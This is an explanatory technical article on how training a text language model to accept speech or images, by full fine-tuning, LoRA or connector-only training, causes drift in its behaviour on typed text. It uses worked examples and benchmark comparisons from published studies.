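# How fine-tuning a language model on one kind of input changes its behaviour on others, and how to limit the change

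## How a text model learns to take speech or images

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. To make such a model accept speech or images, developers usually adapt a trained text model rather than build a new one. They add components that convert sound or pictures into a form the model can process, then train the result on recordings or images paired with the text it should produce. Further training of an already trained model is called fine-tuning.

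Most designs process typed text, speech and images with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning on recordings can therefore change how the model answers typed questions, including which requests it refuses. Any such change, for better or worse, is called text drift.

### From a recording to an answer

*On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a common design with three main parts. An encoder turns the sound wave into a series of vectors, or lists of numbers. A small network called the connector, which many papers call a projector or a modality adapter, converts those vectors into ones that the text model can use. The text model, called the backbone, then produces the output. The encoder and backbone usually come already trained from separate projects, while the connector is typically trained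 from scratch.

*Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) describes speech models built at IBM that shorten a recording in stages. If someone takes three seconds to ask aloud, "How many legs does a spider have?", the system measures the energy of the sound in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, which gives 300 sets of measurements. It joins neighbouring sets in pairs, so the encoder processes 150 vectors. The connector then replaces each run of 15 encoder vectors with 3, leaving 30. The same question in writing would take about eight tokens, so the spoken version is still nearly four times as long, down from nearly forty times before it was shortened.

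Each of the 30 vectors has the same length as a text embedding, the vector that the backbone looks up in a table for each written token. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) uses a backbone with embeddings of 2,560 numbers and a connector with about 18 million parameters (trainable numbers), 0.45% as many as the language model has. The tokens of any typed instruction go through the embedding table as usual. The system replaces a placeholder token in the prompt with the speech vectors, and the backbone processes the speech and text as a single sequence, using the same layers for both.

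A text model takes in images in much the same way as speech. The connector in Granite-speech derives from a design for turning an encoded image into a few token-like vectors. In *Fusion Embedding*, Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026) copied a model's existing image mechanism, including its placeholder tokens, to add sound.

Granite-speech uses this route only to transcribe or translate. To answer the spider question, it would run the backbone a second time, on the transcript. The model in *VoiceTextBlender* (Peng, Puvvada and colleagues, 2024) answers directly from the recording, without a transcript. Its backbone computes a probability for each possible first token of the answer, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

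### What happens inside the backbone

Each layer of the backbone contains several weight matrices, which are grids of numbers. A matrix W takes a token's vector x and returns a new vector, h = Wx, in which every number is a weighted sum of the numbers in x. If W has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), it turns the vector (3, 1) into (5, 1). Changing the 2 to a 3 makes the result (6, 1). It also changes the result for every other vector whose second number is not zero, whether the vector represents speech or text.

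Multiplying by a matrix handles each position separately. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query of a later token with the key of each earlier one, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it adds to the later token. In the notation that Arora and colleagues use for attention inside a connector, and which also fits the backbone:

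Attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. At the position where the backbone begins its answer about spiders, attention can draw on the values at the speech positions where "legs" and "spider" occurred. In an ordinary text model, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

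After the last layer the backbone computes one score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### What training changes

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. For a recording S, a typed prompt X and a reference answer Y, Peng and colleagues minimise −log P(Y | S, X), which is small when the model gives the reference answer a high probability. This is the simplest form of cross-entropy. If the only candidates for the next token are "eight" and "six", and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If that probability rises to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22.

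The training procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, except for weights the developers have frozen. The weight update, ΔW, is a weight matrix after training minus the same matrix before training.

In full fine-tuning every weight of the backbone may change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original matrix W and writes the update as a product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes

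h = Wx + BAx

The matrix A reduces the vector x to r numbers, where r is the rank, and B expands them back to full width. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. Implementations usually also multiply BAx by a constant, α/r, which sets the strength of the update.

LoRA greatly reduces the number of weights to train. In GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, token vectors have 12,288 numbers, so one square attention matrix holds 12,288 × 12,288, or about 151 million, weights. At rank 4, A and B together hold 2 × 4 × 12,288 = 98,304 weights, which is 1,536 times fewer. Developers can keep A and B separate from W and remove them at will, or add BA into W after training so that the model runs at its original speed. Either way, BA multiplies the same input as W, so the update applies to every token that W processes, even though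 LoRA limits the update's form.

### Teachers and students

A reference answer marks one token as right and treats all the others as equally wrong. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued that this discards information. A good image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times higher than the one it gives for a carrot. They trained one network, the student, to match the full set of probabilities from another, the teacher, and called the method distillation.

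Say the teacher gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2, while the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities is −0.8 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.592. Even a perfect copy would score 0.500, because the teacher itself is unsure. KL divergence subtracts that floor:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) = 0.592 − 0.500 = 0.092

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it is not symmetric (swapping teacher and student gives 0.105). With a fixed teacher, the cross-entropy and the KL divergence differ only by a constant, the teacher's entropy, so both losses move the student in the same direction. Hinton and colleagues showed that the gradient for each logit is proportional to the student's probability minus the teacher's. For "yes" that difference is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and because it is negative, a training step raises the student's logit for "yes".

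The natural teacher for a speech model is the text model it was built from. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) uses that original model as the teacher and keeps its weights frozen. The teacher is given the correct text, the student is given the speech, and the loss averages the KL divergence between their next-token predictions. In *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues make their training pairs by converting written questions to speech with a synthesiser. A loss of this kind covers only the student's answers to speech, and Wang and colleagues add a separate term for its answers to typed text.

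### Which parts developers train

The lightest method trains only the connector. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) argues for this because the encoder already represents sound and the backbone already follows instructions, so only the link between them is missing. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes early audio stages that train first the connector alone, then the connector and audio encoder together, with the backbone frozen throughout.

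A middle option is to add LoRA to the backbone. Saon and colleagues train the connector and rank-64 LoRA on the query and value matrices together, with the encoder frozen. Peng and colleagues use rank 32 on both the attention and the feed-forward layers, and train the encoder too. *NAVER LABS System Re-implementation for the IWSLT 2026 Instruction-Following Task* (2026) trains in three stages, first the connector, then LoRA on text alone, and finally both together.

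The most extensive recipe trains the whole model, though seldom from the first step. *FireRedAudio* (2026) keeps the backbone frozen until the connector has stabilised, then trains the encoder, connector and backbone together on 990 billion tokens, of which 200 billion are text only. The backbone gets a lower peak learning rate than the audio parts, so each step changes its weights less. *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) follows a similar order and, once the whole model is trainable, mixes audio tasks one-to-one with text. Mixing in the kind of input the model was originally trained on is called replay.

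Freezing the backbone protects text performance, but the usual reason for training it is that frozen backbones handle speech less well. Peng and colleagues found this in their experiments. Wang and colleagues point to Freeze-Omni, a model with a frozen backbone, which scored 54.72 on spoken questions, while its backbone scored 79.14 on the same questions in writing. A weak connector would also produce such a gap, so these scores don't establish that freezing caused it. *Alignment Is All You Need* holds that a well-trained connector can draw out the backbone's abilities without further fine-tuning.

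### Forgetting, and what "preserved" can mean

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Wang and colleagues measure it by giving the same typed questions to a speech model and to the text model it was built from. On VoiceBench, a collection of seven tests, the speech model LLaMA-Omni scored 74.26 overall and its text model scored 81.43. Text drift also includes changes that are not losses. Compared with its text model, LLaMA-Omni scored lower on a test of following instructions (50.96 against 76.72) but higher on a set of science questions (79.34 against 72.53).

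LoRA leaves the original weights W unchanged in storage, but the adapted model computes with W + BA, where BA is the learned update. Peng and colleagues found that LoRA training on speech alone badly damaged performance on text. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, a review by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), nevertheless lists protection against forgetting among LoRA's advantages, because W stays intact.

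When developers write that their model preserves text behaviour, they may mean any of three things, and the differences matter.

The strictest standard is exact preservation, meaning that text-only input goes through the same operations on the same weights as in the original model. Connector-only training meets this standard automatically, so *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* can put the drift in its frozen stage at "strictly zero". Saon and colleagues meet it by switching LoRA off whenever a prompt contains no audio. Tonmoy and colleagues, whose model produces vectors for search rather than text, note two limits. Outputs match bit for bit only when the hardware and numerical precision are the same, because arithmetic routines differ slightly between machines. Their guarantee also covers only inputs without audio, because the added parts change how the model processes text tokens in a mixed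 input.

A looser meaning is that the output distributions stay close. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) measures drift after training for reasoning as the KL divergence between the new model's answers and the base model's answers to the same prompts, and the same measure would work for speech. A small divergence can still change what the user sees. If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" go from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55, the KL divergence is only 0.020, but the preferred answer has switched. In the earlier example the divergence was larger, at 0.092, but both models preferred "yes".

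Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied how such distances lead to changed choices, using 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, was the better guide. The share of positions where the top token changed was typically about equal to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. None of those copies came from speech training, so the ratio may not hold for models trained on speech. Any average also depends on the prompts used to compute it, because a model can stay close to the original on thousands of ordinary questions and move far from it on a few dangerous ones.

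The weakest meaning, and the one that benchmark tables support, is equal scores. If two models' distributions over whole answers are close, their scores on the same prompts are nearly equal. *TMS* (2026) proves that, for a score between 0 and 1, the expected score on a prompt changes by at most twice the total variation between the two distributions. Nearly equal scores do not imply close distributions, because a score is an average and opposite changes cancel. For example, if a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and then 50 right answers become wrong and 50 wrong ones become right, it still scores 70% even though 100 answers have changed.

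*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with copies that stored their numbers at lower precision. Across six compression schemes and seven tests, accuracy changed by 0 to 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, not counting wrong answers that became different wrong answers. The switches in each direction nearly cancelled out, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta and colleagues' explanation is that models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more easily, and some of them change to the right option. In a test of open-ended dialogue, the copies with many switched answers did significantly worse than the originals.

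## How an update learned from speech reaches text

Once the connector has turned a recording into vectors, the backbone multiplies them by the same matrices that it uses for typed words. After fine-tuning, an adapted layer computes

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

for every token x. Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025), in *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*, work with models that take images, and they describe ΔWx as a residual, a correction added to the token's vector. An ordinary adapter adds it at every position, including the typed prompt and the answer. Nothing in the formula depends on where x came from.

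A small example shows how much an update learned from speech affects text. Suppose each token is a vector of two numbers, and let the layer's weight matrix W be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. A speech token is s = (1, 0) and a text token is t = (0.6, 0.8), so both have length 1. Training on speech has produced the update ΔW = u vᵀ, with v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 0.5). To apply the update, the layer multiplies the matching numbers in v and the token and sums the results, which gives their dot product. It then multiplies u by the dot product and adds the result to its output.

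For the speech token the dot product is 1, so s moves to (1, 0.5). For the text token it is 0.6, so t moves by (0, 0.3) to (0.6, 1.1). The text token moves 0.6 times as far as the speech token, although the training used no text. Only a token whose dot product with v is 0, such as (0, 1), would stay unchanged.

Gradient descent produces updates of this form. When the loss comes from one token x at one layer, the gradient for W is g xᵀ, where g records how the loss changes with each number in the layer's output. A step of size η on the speech token s gives ΔW = −η g sᵀ. Setting η = 0.5 and g = (0, −1) gives the update above. This update responds to the direction of the speech token, and the 0.6 is s · t, the overlap between the two tokens. Real training adds up one such product for every token in every example.

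### What one step on speech does to a text answer

The same reasoning covers the whole network. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, derive the effect of one training step on examples that the model had already mastered. In the notation of the speech case, their result is

change in text loss ≈ −η ∇L(text) · ∇L(speech)

where ∇L is the list of gradients for all the weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step on speech also improves the text answer. If they point in opposing directions, it makes the text answer worse.

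For a single layer and a single pair of tokens, the product equals the overlap of the inputs (s · t) times the overlap of the output gradients. In the example, s · t is 0.6. Suppose the text loss rises when the second output number rises, so that its output gradient is (0, 1). The speech gradient is (0, −1), so their overlap is −1, and the text loss changes by −0.5 × (−1) × 0.6 = +0.3. If the text loss fell when that number rose, the same step would lower the loss by 0.3. Training on speech can therefore lower the loss on some typed questions and raise it on others, which fits the mixed changes in LLaMA-Omni's scores.

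A related formula, from Ren and Sutherland in 2024, gives the change in the answer's probabilities instead of its loss. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) states it as

Δ log π(y | x′) = −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y) + smaller terms

Here x is the training example, y is its target, and x′ is another input. G is the error on the training example. For cross-entropy or distillation, this is the difference between the model's probabilities and the target's. K is the product of the gradients of the logits on the two inputs, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes as the inputs' similarity in the model's gradient space. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities.

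If x is a recording and x′ a typed question, G contains only the error on the recording. The speech loss has no term that grows as the typed answer drifts, so it doesn't correct the drift. The changes shrink once the model fits the speech data, however far the text answers have drifted by then.

The formula also explains why training only the connector doesn't change the model's behaviour on text. A typed question never passes through the connector, so its gradient for the connector's weights is zero, and so is the overlap. In the backbone, speech and text should overlap more as the connector improves, because the backbone can then process speech more like text. A model trained on writing can answer spoken questions only because of this shared processing.

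These formulas describe one small step, but fine-tuning takes thousands, and K changes during training. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) measured K while language models trained. Its directional structure stayed very stable even though its size changed, so the initial K was still a good guide later in training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) applies the formula to models that take images, and relies on a similar finding by Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one input on another stays roughly constant.

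Yang, Zhan and colleagues tested the account directly, though they used typed questions for both training and testing. They sorted the questions in four benchmarks into those a model answered correctly and those it got wrong, then trained it on the wrong ones. Among the correctly answered questions whose gradients opposed the training, they compared the most strongly opposed third with the most weakly opposed third. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 120 questions in the strongly opposed group (36.0%) and 3 in the weakly opposed group (0.9%). Most of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark showed a similar gap. The clearest exception was a Llama model on medical questions, which forgot 12.6% of the strongly opposed group and 11.1% of the weakly opposed group.

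Yang, Zhan and colleagues also split the product into the contributions of individual weights, and found that the positive contributions generally offset only part of the negative ones. In the same Qwen model on MMLU, 49.6% of the weights contributed +710 and the other 50.4% contributed −1,242, which leaves −532. When they froze the weights with negative contributions, the model forgot none of the mastered questions used to pick those weights, and it learned 189 new ones instead of 127. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because they changed the overlap and the forgetting disappeared.

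### Why low rank does not protect text

In a LoRA update BA of rank r, the matrix A computes r numbers from each token, and the correction to the layer's output depends only on those numbers. In a layer 2,560 numbers wide, a rank-64 update ignores 2,496 independent directions, but a text token is unaffected only if all 64 of its numbers are zero. The speech loss does not penalise A for responding to the directions that text uses. The update in the worked example has rank 1, the lowest possible, and it still changes the output for the text token.

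The first step of LoRA training shows that a lower rank makes the effect on any one text token less predictable without making it smaller on average. B starts at zero and A at random values, so plain gradient descent changes only B in this step. The text token's share of the speech shift is then (As · At) / (As · As) instead of s · t. If the entries of A are independent draws from a normal distribution, that share still averages 0.6 across draws. It typically differs from 0.6 by about 0.1 at rank 64 and by almost 0.6 at rank 4.

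An update's rank also doesn't limit how far it can move a token. With u = (0, 5), the update would still have rank 1, but it would move the text token by 3, several times the token's length.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses earlier theory to explain why LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning does. When LoRA covers all the layers, the matrix of gradient overlaps between examples is approximately the same as in full fine-tuning. This approximation also implies that, early in training, LoRA should change behaviour on other inputs about as much as full fine-tuning does.

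### The answer is text either way

So far the text token has received only part of a correction for speech, but many corrections come from text positions. When the model trains on the spoken spider question, it may have to predict "eight" after the written words "A spider has". The vectors of those three words are the same in the first layer as if a user had typed them, but they differ in later layers because attention has mixed in information from the recording.

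Suppose t is the vector for one of these answer tokens. A training step at that position produces an update that shifts the output in proportion to the input's dot product with t. Since t · t = 1, the same token in a typed conversation gets the full shift, while the speech token gets 0.6 of it. Even the first word of the answer is usually predicted from a text position, the marker that opens the model's turn. The spoken question takes up 30 vectors, but a long answer can run to hundreds of tokens.

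An ordinary adapter therefore trains directly on text, in a context that also contains speech. Luo and colleagues believe applying the adapter to all tokens unnecessarily disturbs the backbone's text behaviour.

### Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning

Overlap determines where an update acts, but how much the model forgets also depends on the update's size and the directions it changes. LoRA and full fine-tuning can differ in both, and researchers have reached conflicting results.

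The usual starting point is a comparison by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B, a text model, on programming or mathematics, either with raw documents or with questions and answers. To measure forgetting they averaged its scores on three tests of common sense and school science. Higher scores mean that the model retained more:

| Training data | LoRA rank | Score after LoRA | Score after full fine-tuning |
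|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw | 256 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Code, questions and answers | 64 | 0.509 | 0.414 |
| Mathematics, raw | 256 | 0.616 | 0.613 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 256 | 0.567 | 0.559 |

LoRA had a large advantage for code and almost none for mathematics, but it also tended to learn less. On a programming test, the rank-64 model trained on questions and answers scored 0.417 after four passes through the data, while the best score for full fine-tuning was 0.497. A model that changes less will forget less, so it is fairer to compare models that have learned equally well. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on that programming test and still forgot less. With mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

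In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, a small text model, on six classification tasks with both methods until the two reached equal accuracy, and found that LoRA again forgot less. They then compared how the methods had changed the weights. Any matrix is a sum of terms σ u vᵀ, where the singular vectors v and u are the term's input and output directions and the singular value σ is its strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest existing terms, whereas LoRA added strong new ones, unlike any in the original matrix, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions.

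They tested whether these new terms cause forgetting by weakening them after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, they reduced the strongest new term in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on mathematics by only 0.1%. Weakening original terms of similar strength made forgetting worse. So part of the forgetting was unnecessary for the new skill.

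LoRA's advantage also depended on the training settings. At high learning rates, LoRA gained more intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning. It also did worse when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. The lowest ranks deteriorated most. A speech model trained in several LoRA stages, with a merge after each, might have the same problem.

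Thinking Machines' article finds that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on data sets typical of post-training. This is compatible with the picture above, because the article measures only how well the models learn, and two methods can reach the same loss on a new task while doing different amounts of damage to other abilities. The article also finds that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A comparison that gives both the same rate can therefore make LoRA seem to do less damage only because it has learned less.

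Results from 2026 are still mixed. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, another small text model, on a series of tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But full fine-tuning finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so LoRA had again learned less.

*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found the reverse when it taught clinical guidelines to a Qwen model. The model lost an average of 6.0 points on unrelated tests after LoRA, and 1.9 or 4.7 points, depending on the training set, after full fine-tuning. The gap was widest on an instruction-following test, and the paper suggests intruder dimensions as the reason. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a reasoning model did significantly worse on two programming benchmarks after rank-8 LoRA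 than after full fine-tuning.

Poor controls may explain some of the disagreement. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, reviewed 64 papers that compare LoRA-like methods. Only seven clearly chose each method's learning rate from at least three candidates on separate validation data, and only nine clearly trained both methods more than once to estimate chance variation.

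Li and colleagues tuned six fine-tuning methods separately, ran each three times, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. Plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently, but the six did not include full fine-tuning. For all six, restoring the strongest terms of the original matrix reduced forgetting most. Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute forgetting to strong new terms, while Li and colleagues attribute it to changes in strong original ones. Both explanations could describe the same disturbance.

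On balance, LoRA often causes less forgetting, especially at moderate learning rates and in a single round of training. This isn't guaranteed, and some of the reduction reflects weaker learning. All these language-model comparisons also used text for both the old skill and the new one.

*Mellow* (Deshmukh, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) reports how well a small audio model learned audio tasks, but not whether its text ability changed. The model scored 28.6 on a test of audio understanding with the backbone frozen, 39.1 with rank-8 LoRA, 44.4 with rank 256 and 46.3 with full fine-tuning. A developer who lowers the rank to protect text ability may therefore lose some audio skill. Peng and colleagues found that LoRA training on speech alone badly damaged text ability, so developers can't rely on LoRA by itself to protect it.

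### A case of small drift

Training on speech with an ordinary adapter doesn't always cause large changes. In *ParaBridge*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Omni-thinking, a model that already accepted speech, to take account of how a question sounds, so that it would, for example, be more careful when a child asks about using a kitchen knife. They attached rank-64 LoRA to all 48 layers and trained on 1,000 recordings. The teacher was the same model with an added instruction to attend to the voice and background sounds, and the student learned to give similar answers without that instruction.

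The share of answers that responded properly to such cues rose from 14.6% to 40.3%. Average scores on two general audio benchmarks fell by 0.22 and 0.35 points, and the score on GPQA, a set of difficult written science questions, rose by 0.09.

To find where the model had changed, Wang, Ni and colleagues gave 600 recordings to the original and trained versions and compared their internal vectors layer by layer. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is 1 when the two sets of vectors have the same arrangement. It stayed above 0.998 through layer 46, then fell to 0.966 at layer 47 and 0.907 at layer 48, the last. Every layer had an adapter, so the placement of the adapters did not force the change to be concentrated in the last two layers.

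They also copied internal vectors from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time. Copying at the middle layers they tested barely changed the next-token probabilities (a KL divergence of at most 0.0011), while copying at layer 47 changed them much more (1.10). They conclude that training mainly changed how the model turns its existing representation of the sound into words, and that this explains why the model kept its general abilities.

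That explanation is plausible for audio but less certain for text, because all 600 inputs were recordings and typed questions also go through the last two layers. CKA also ignores any shift that is the same for every input, so it could have missed one. The model's selection of experts, its specialised sub-networks, changed most at layer 19, far from the end.

Some of the scores behind the stable averages also changed by larger amounts. The score on one part of GPQA rose by 5.5 points, while the score on a science quiz within one of the audio benchmarks fell by 4.3. Wang, Ni and colleagues ran each test once and give no error bars, so some of these changes may be noise.

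Under the overlap account, the drift may also have been small because the error G was probably small for many tokens from the start. The original model already understood speech, and its teacher differed from it only by an instruction. A comparison in *ParaBridge* supports the idea that the training signal matters. When Wang, Ni and colleagues trained another version with the same backbone and LoRA settings to reproduce selected answers word for word, its GPQA score fell from 71.3 to 68.5.

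## How much text ability is lost, and why it goes unnoticed

Other speech models have changed far more than the one in *ParaBridge*. The clearest case is VoiceTextBlender, because Peng and colleagues trained the same model in four ways and tested every version on both speech and text. The backbone was Gemma, a 2.5-billion-parameter text model that they had already trained to follow typed instructions.

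Three versions used only speech data. The first trained LoRA in the backbone from the start, and the second kept the backbone frozen. The third, a two-stage version, kept it frozen for 100,000 steps and then trained LoRA for 15,000 more. A fourth, joint version, which became VoiceTextBlender, trained LoRA on a mixture of speech data and typed conversations.

| Test | Original text model | LoRA, speech only | Frozen backbone | Two stages | LoRA, speech and text |
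|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speech** | | | | | |
| Transcription (word error rate, %) | – | 6.20 | 8.81 | 7.24 | 6.26 |
| Translation (BLEU) | – | 31.2 | 25.3 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| Questions about financial recordings | – | 0.828 | 0.028 | 0.666 | 0.828 |
| Questions about spoken passages | – | 0.687 | 0.121 | 0.529 | 0.684 |
| Spoken chat (AIR-Bench) | – | 6.26 | 3.22 | 5.29 | 6.31 |
| Spoken instructions (IFEval) | – | 0.181 | 0.150 | 0.135 | 0.191 |
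| **Text** | | | | | |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.248 | 0.024 | 0.248 | 0.068 | 0.236 |
| Typed instructions (IFEval) | 0.209 | 0.129 | 0.209 | 0.187 | 0.224 |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.300 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.355 | 0.246 | 0.355 | 0.259 | 0.348 |

Word error rate counts the mistakes in a transcript, so lower is better. Higher is better in every other row. The transcription score is an average across four languages, and the translation score is an average across six language pairs.

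Training LoRA on speech alone cut the GSM8K score from 0.248 to 0.024 and the BBH score from 0.332 to 0.002. The MMLU score fell to about the level of random guessing on four-option questions. On the 14 speech scores behind the table, however, the speech-only version beat the joint version on seven, tied on two and lost on five, usually by a small margin. A team that tested only speech would have had no reason to suspect the loss of text ability and might have chosen the speech-only version.

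The frozen version kept every text score but could barely answer questions about financial recordings, scoring 0.028 where the joint version scored 0.828.

A BBH score of 0.002 is worse than guessing, since many of the test's questions offer only a few options. The speech-only model had probably stopped giving answers in the form the test expects, so some of the fall may reflect a change in format rather than lost reasoning. Someone typing a question gets a wrong answer in either case. The IFEval results also suggest that the model had not entirely lost its abilities. Peng and colleagues made the spoken version of that test by converting the typed one to speech, and the speech-only model scored 0.181 on the spoken instructions and 0.129 on the typed ones.

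### Lost ability and poor alignment

A speech model usually answers spoken questions worse than its backbone answered typed ones. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, measured how much of this shortfall comes from damage to the backbone. They added speech to two Llama and two Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 637,283 short dialogues with synthesised speech, once with full fine-tuning and once with rank-8 LoRA, and tested both versions on 4,947 questions from VoiceBench.

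On a scale of 0 to 100, the original models averaged 69.3. After training, the models averaged 60.5 on typed questions and 44.1 on spoken ones. The total shortfall can therefore be split in two:

69.3 − 44.1 ≈ (69.3 − 60.5) + (60.5 − 44.1)

The first bracket, 8.79 points before rounding, is lost text ability, because it compares scores on typed questions before and after training. The second, 16.46 points, is the further loss when the same trained model is given the questions as audio, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to poor alignment between speech and text. They write both figures as percentages, but the figures are points on the score scale.

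The baseline of 69.3 matches the scores the original models got when Whisper, a speech recogniser, transcribed the questions for them. Any transcription errors would lower that baseline, so the true loss of text ability may be slightly larger.

The average also hides a large difference between the two training methods:

| Training method | Typed questions | Spoken questions | Text ability lost | Gap between typed and spoken |
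|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 55.2 | 44.1 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| LoRA | 65.9 | 44.0 | 3.4 | 21.9 |

The speech scores are practically equal, but full fine-tuning reduced text ability four times as much. It also produced the smaller gap between typed and spoken questions, but only because the typed score fell further. A developer who doesn't compare the trained model with the original could mistake the smaller gap for better alignment.

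Cuervo, Seto and colleagues made that comparison for several released speech models in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), using typed versions of six tests of knowledge and reasoning. GLM-4-Voice scored 13.6 points lower on average than its text backbone. Qwen2.5-Omni lost 3.3 points, DiVA 3.0 and Qwen2-Audio 2.2.

DiVA's loss of text ability is odd because its developers reported freezing the backbone. Cuervo and colleagues found that the released weights differed from those of Llama-3.1-8B, the text model they appeared to come from. A description of the training method is therefore a poor substitute for testing the released model.

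### Losses in models that take images

Image training can do as much damage. In *GenieBlue*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned BlueLM-3B, a small text model for phones, on 7 million examples, most with images. Its average over seven text tests fell from 60.2 to 43.8, and its score on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, fell from 38.9 to 19.3. About 1.5 million of the examples contained only text, which was evidently not enough to prevent the loss.

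They also tested image models that other groups had released. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 4.6% lower than its text backbone on MATH, but 18.8% lower on MT-Bench, a test of open conversation in which another model grades the answers. InternVL2.5-4B, which has the same backbone, lost 10.6% on MATH and 15.0% on MT-Bench. A developer who checked only mathematics would have underestimated the loss in both models. Wings, which was designed to prevent text forgetting, lost 36.6% on MATH and 21.0% on MT-Bench.

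Teaching a model to produce images can also reduce its text ability. In *Exploiting Mixture-of-Experts Redundancy Unlocks Multi-modal Generative Abilities* (Dutt, Hanspal and colleagues, 2025), doing so with ordinary LoRA lowered the model's average over nine text tests from 60.5 to 45.1. With an adapter that acted only on image tokens, the average was 60.3.

Other image models have lost little text ability, and some have improved. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of LLaVA, a family of models that answer questions about pictures, with the language models they were built from. Two were built from Vicuna and matched or beat it on most of eight text tests. The third was built from Mistral and did worse than Mistral on seven.

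All three scored lower than their backbones on GSM8K and higher on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. To understand the gains, Ratzlaff and colleagues sampled 20 CommonsenseQA questions per model that the image model had answered correctly and its backbone had not. In 60% of these cases, a picture could have supplied the relevant knowledge, such as where cars usually travel at high speed. It is plausible that the models learned this knowledge from images, but the sample can't show how often image training helped overall, because it included only questions that the backbone got wrong and the image model got right.

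### What separates mild cases from severe ones

A common explanation for severe losses is that the training tasks were too narrow. Lu, Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Speech-IFEval*, suggest that early speech models such as SALMONN and LTU-AS learned to answer in rigid formats because they were trained on examples made for specific tasks. The VoiceTextBlender results fit this account. Transcription and translation supplied about three-quarters of the joint version's training samples, and every sample for a given task and language used the same written instruction. A model trained mostly on such examples may well stop working through mathematics problems step by step.

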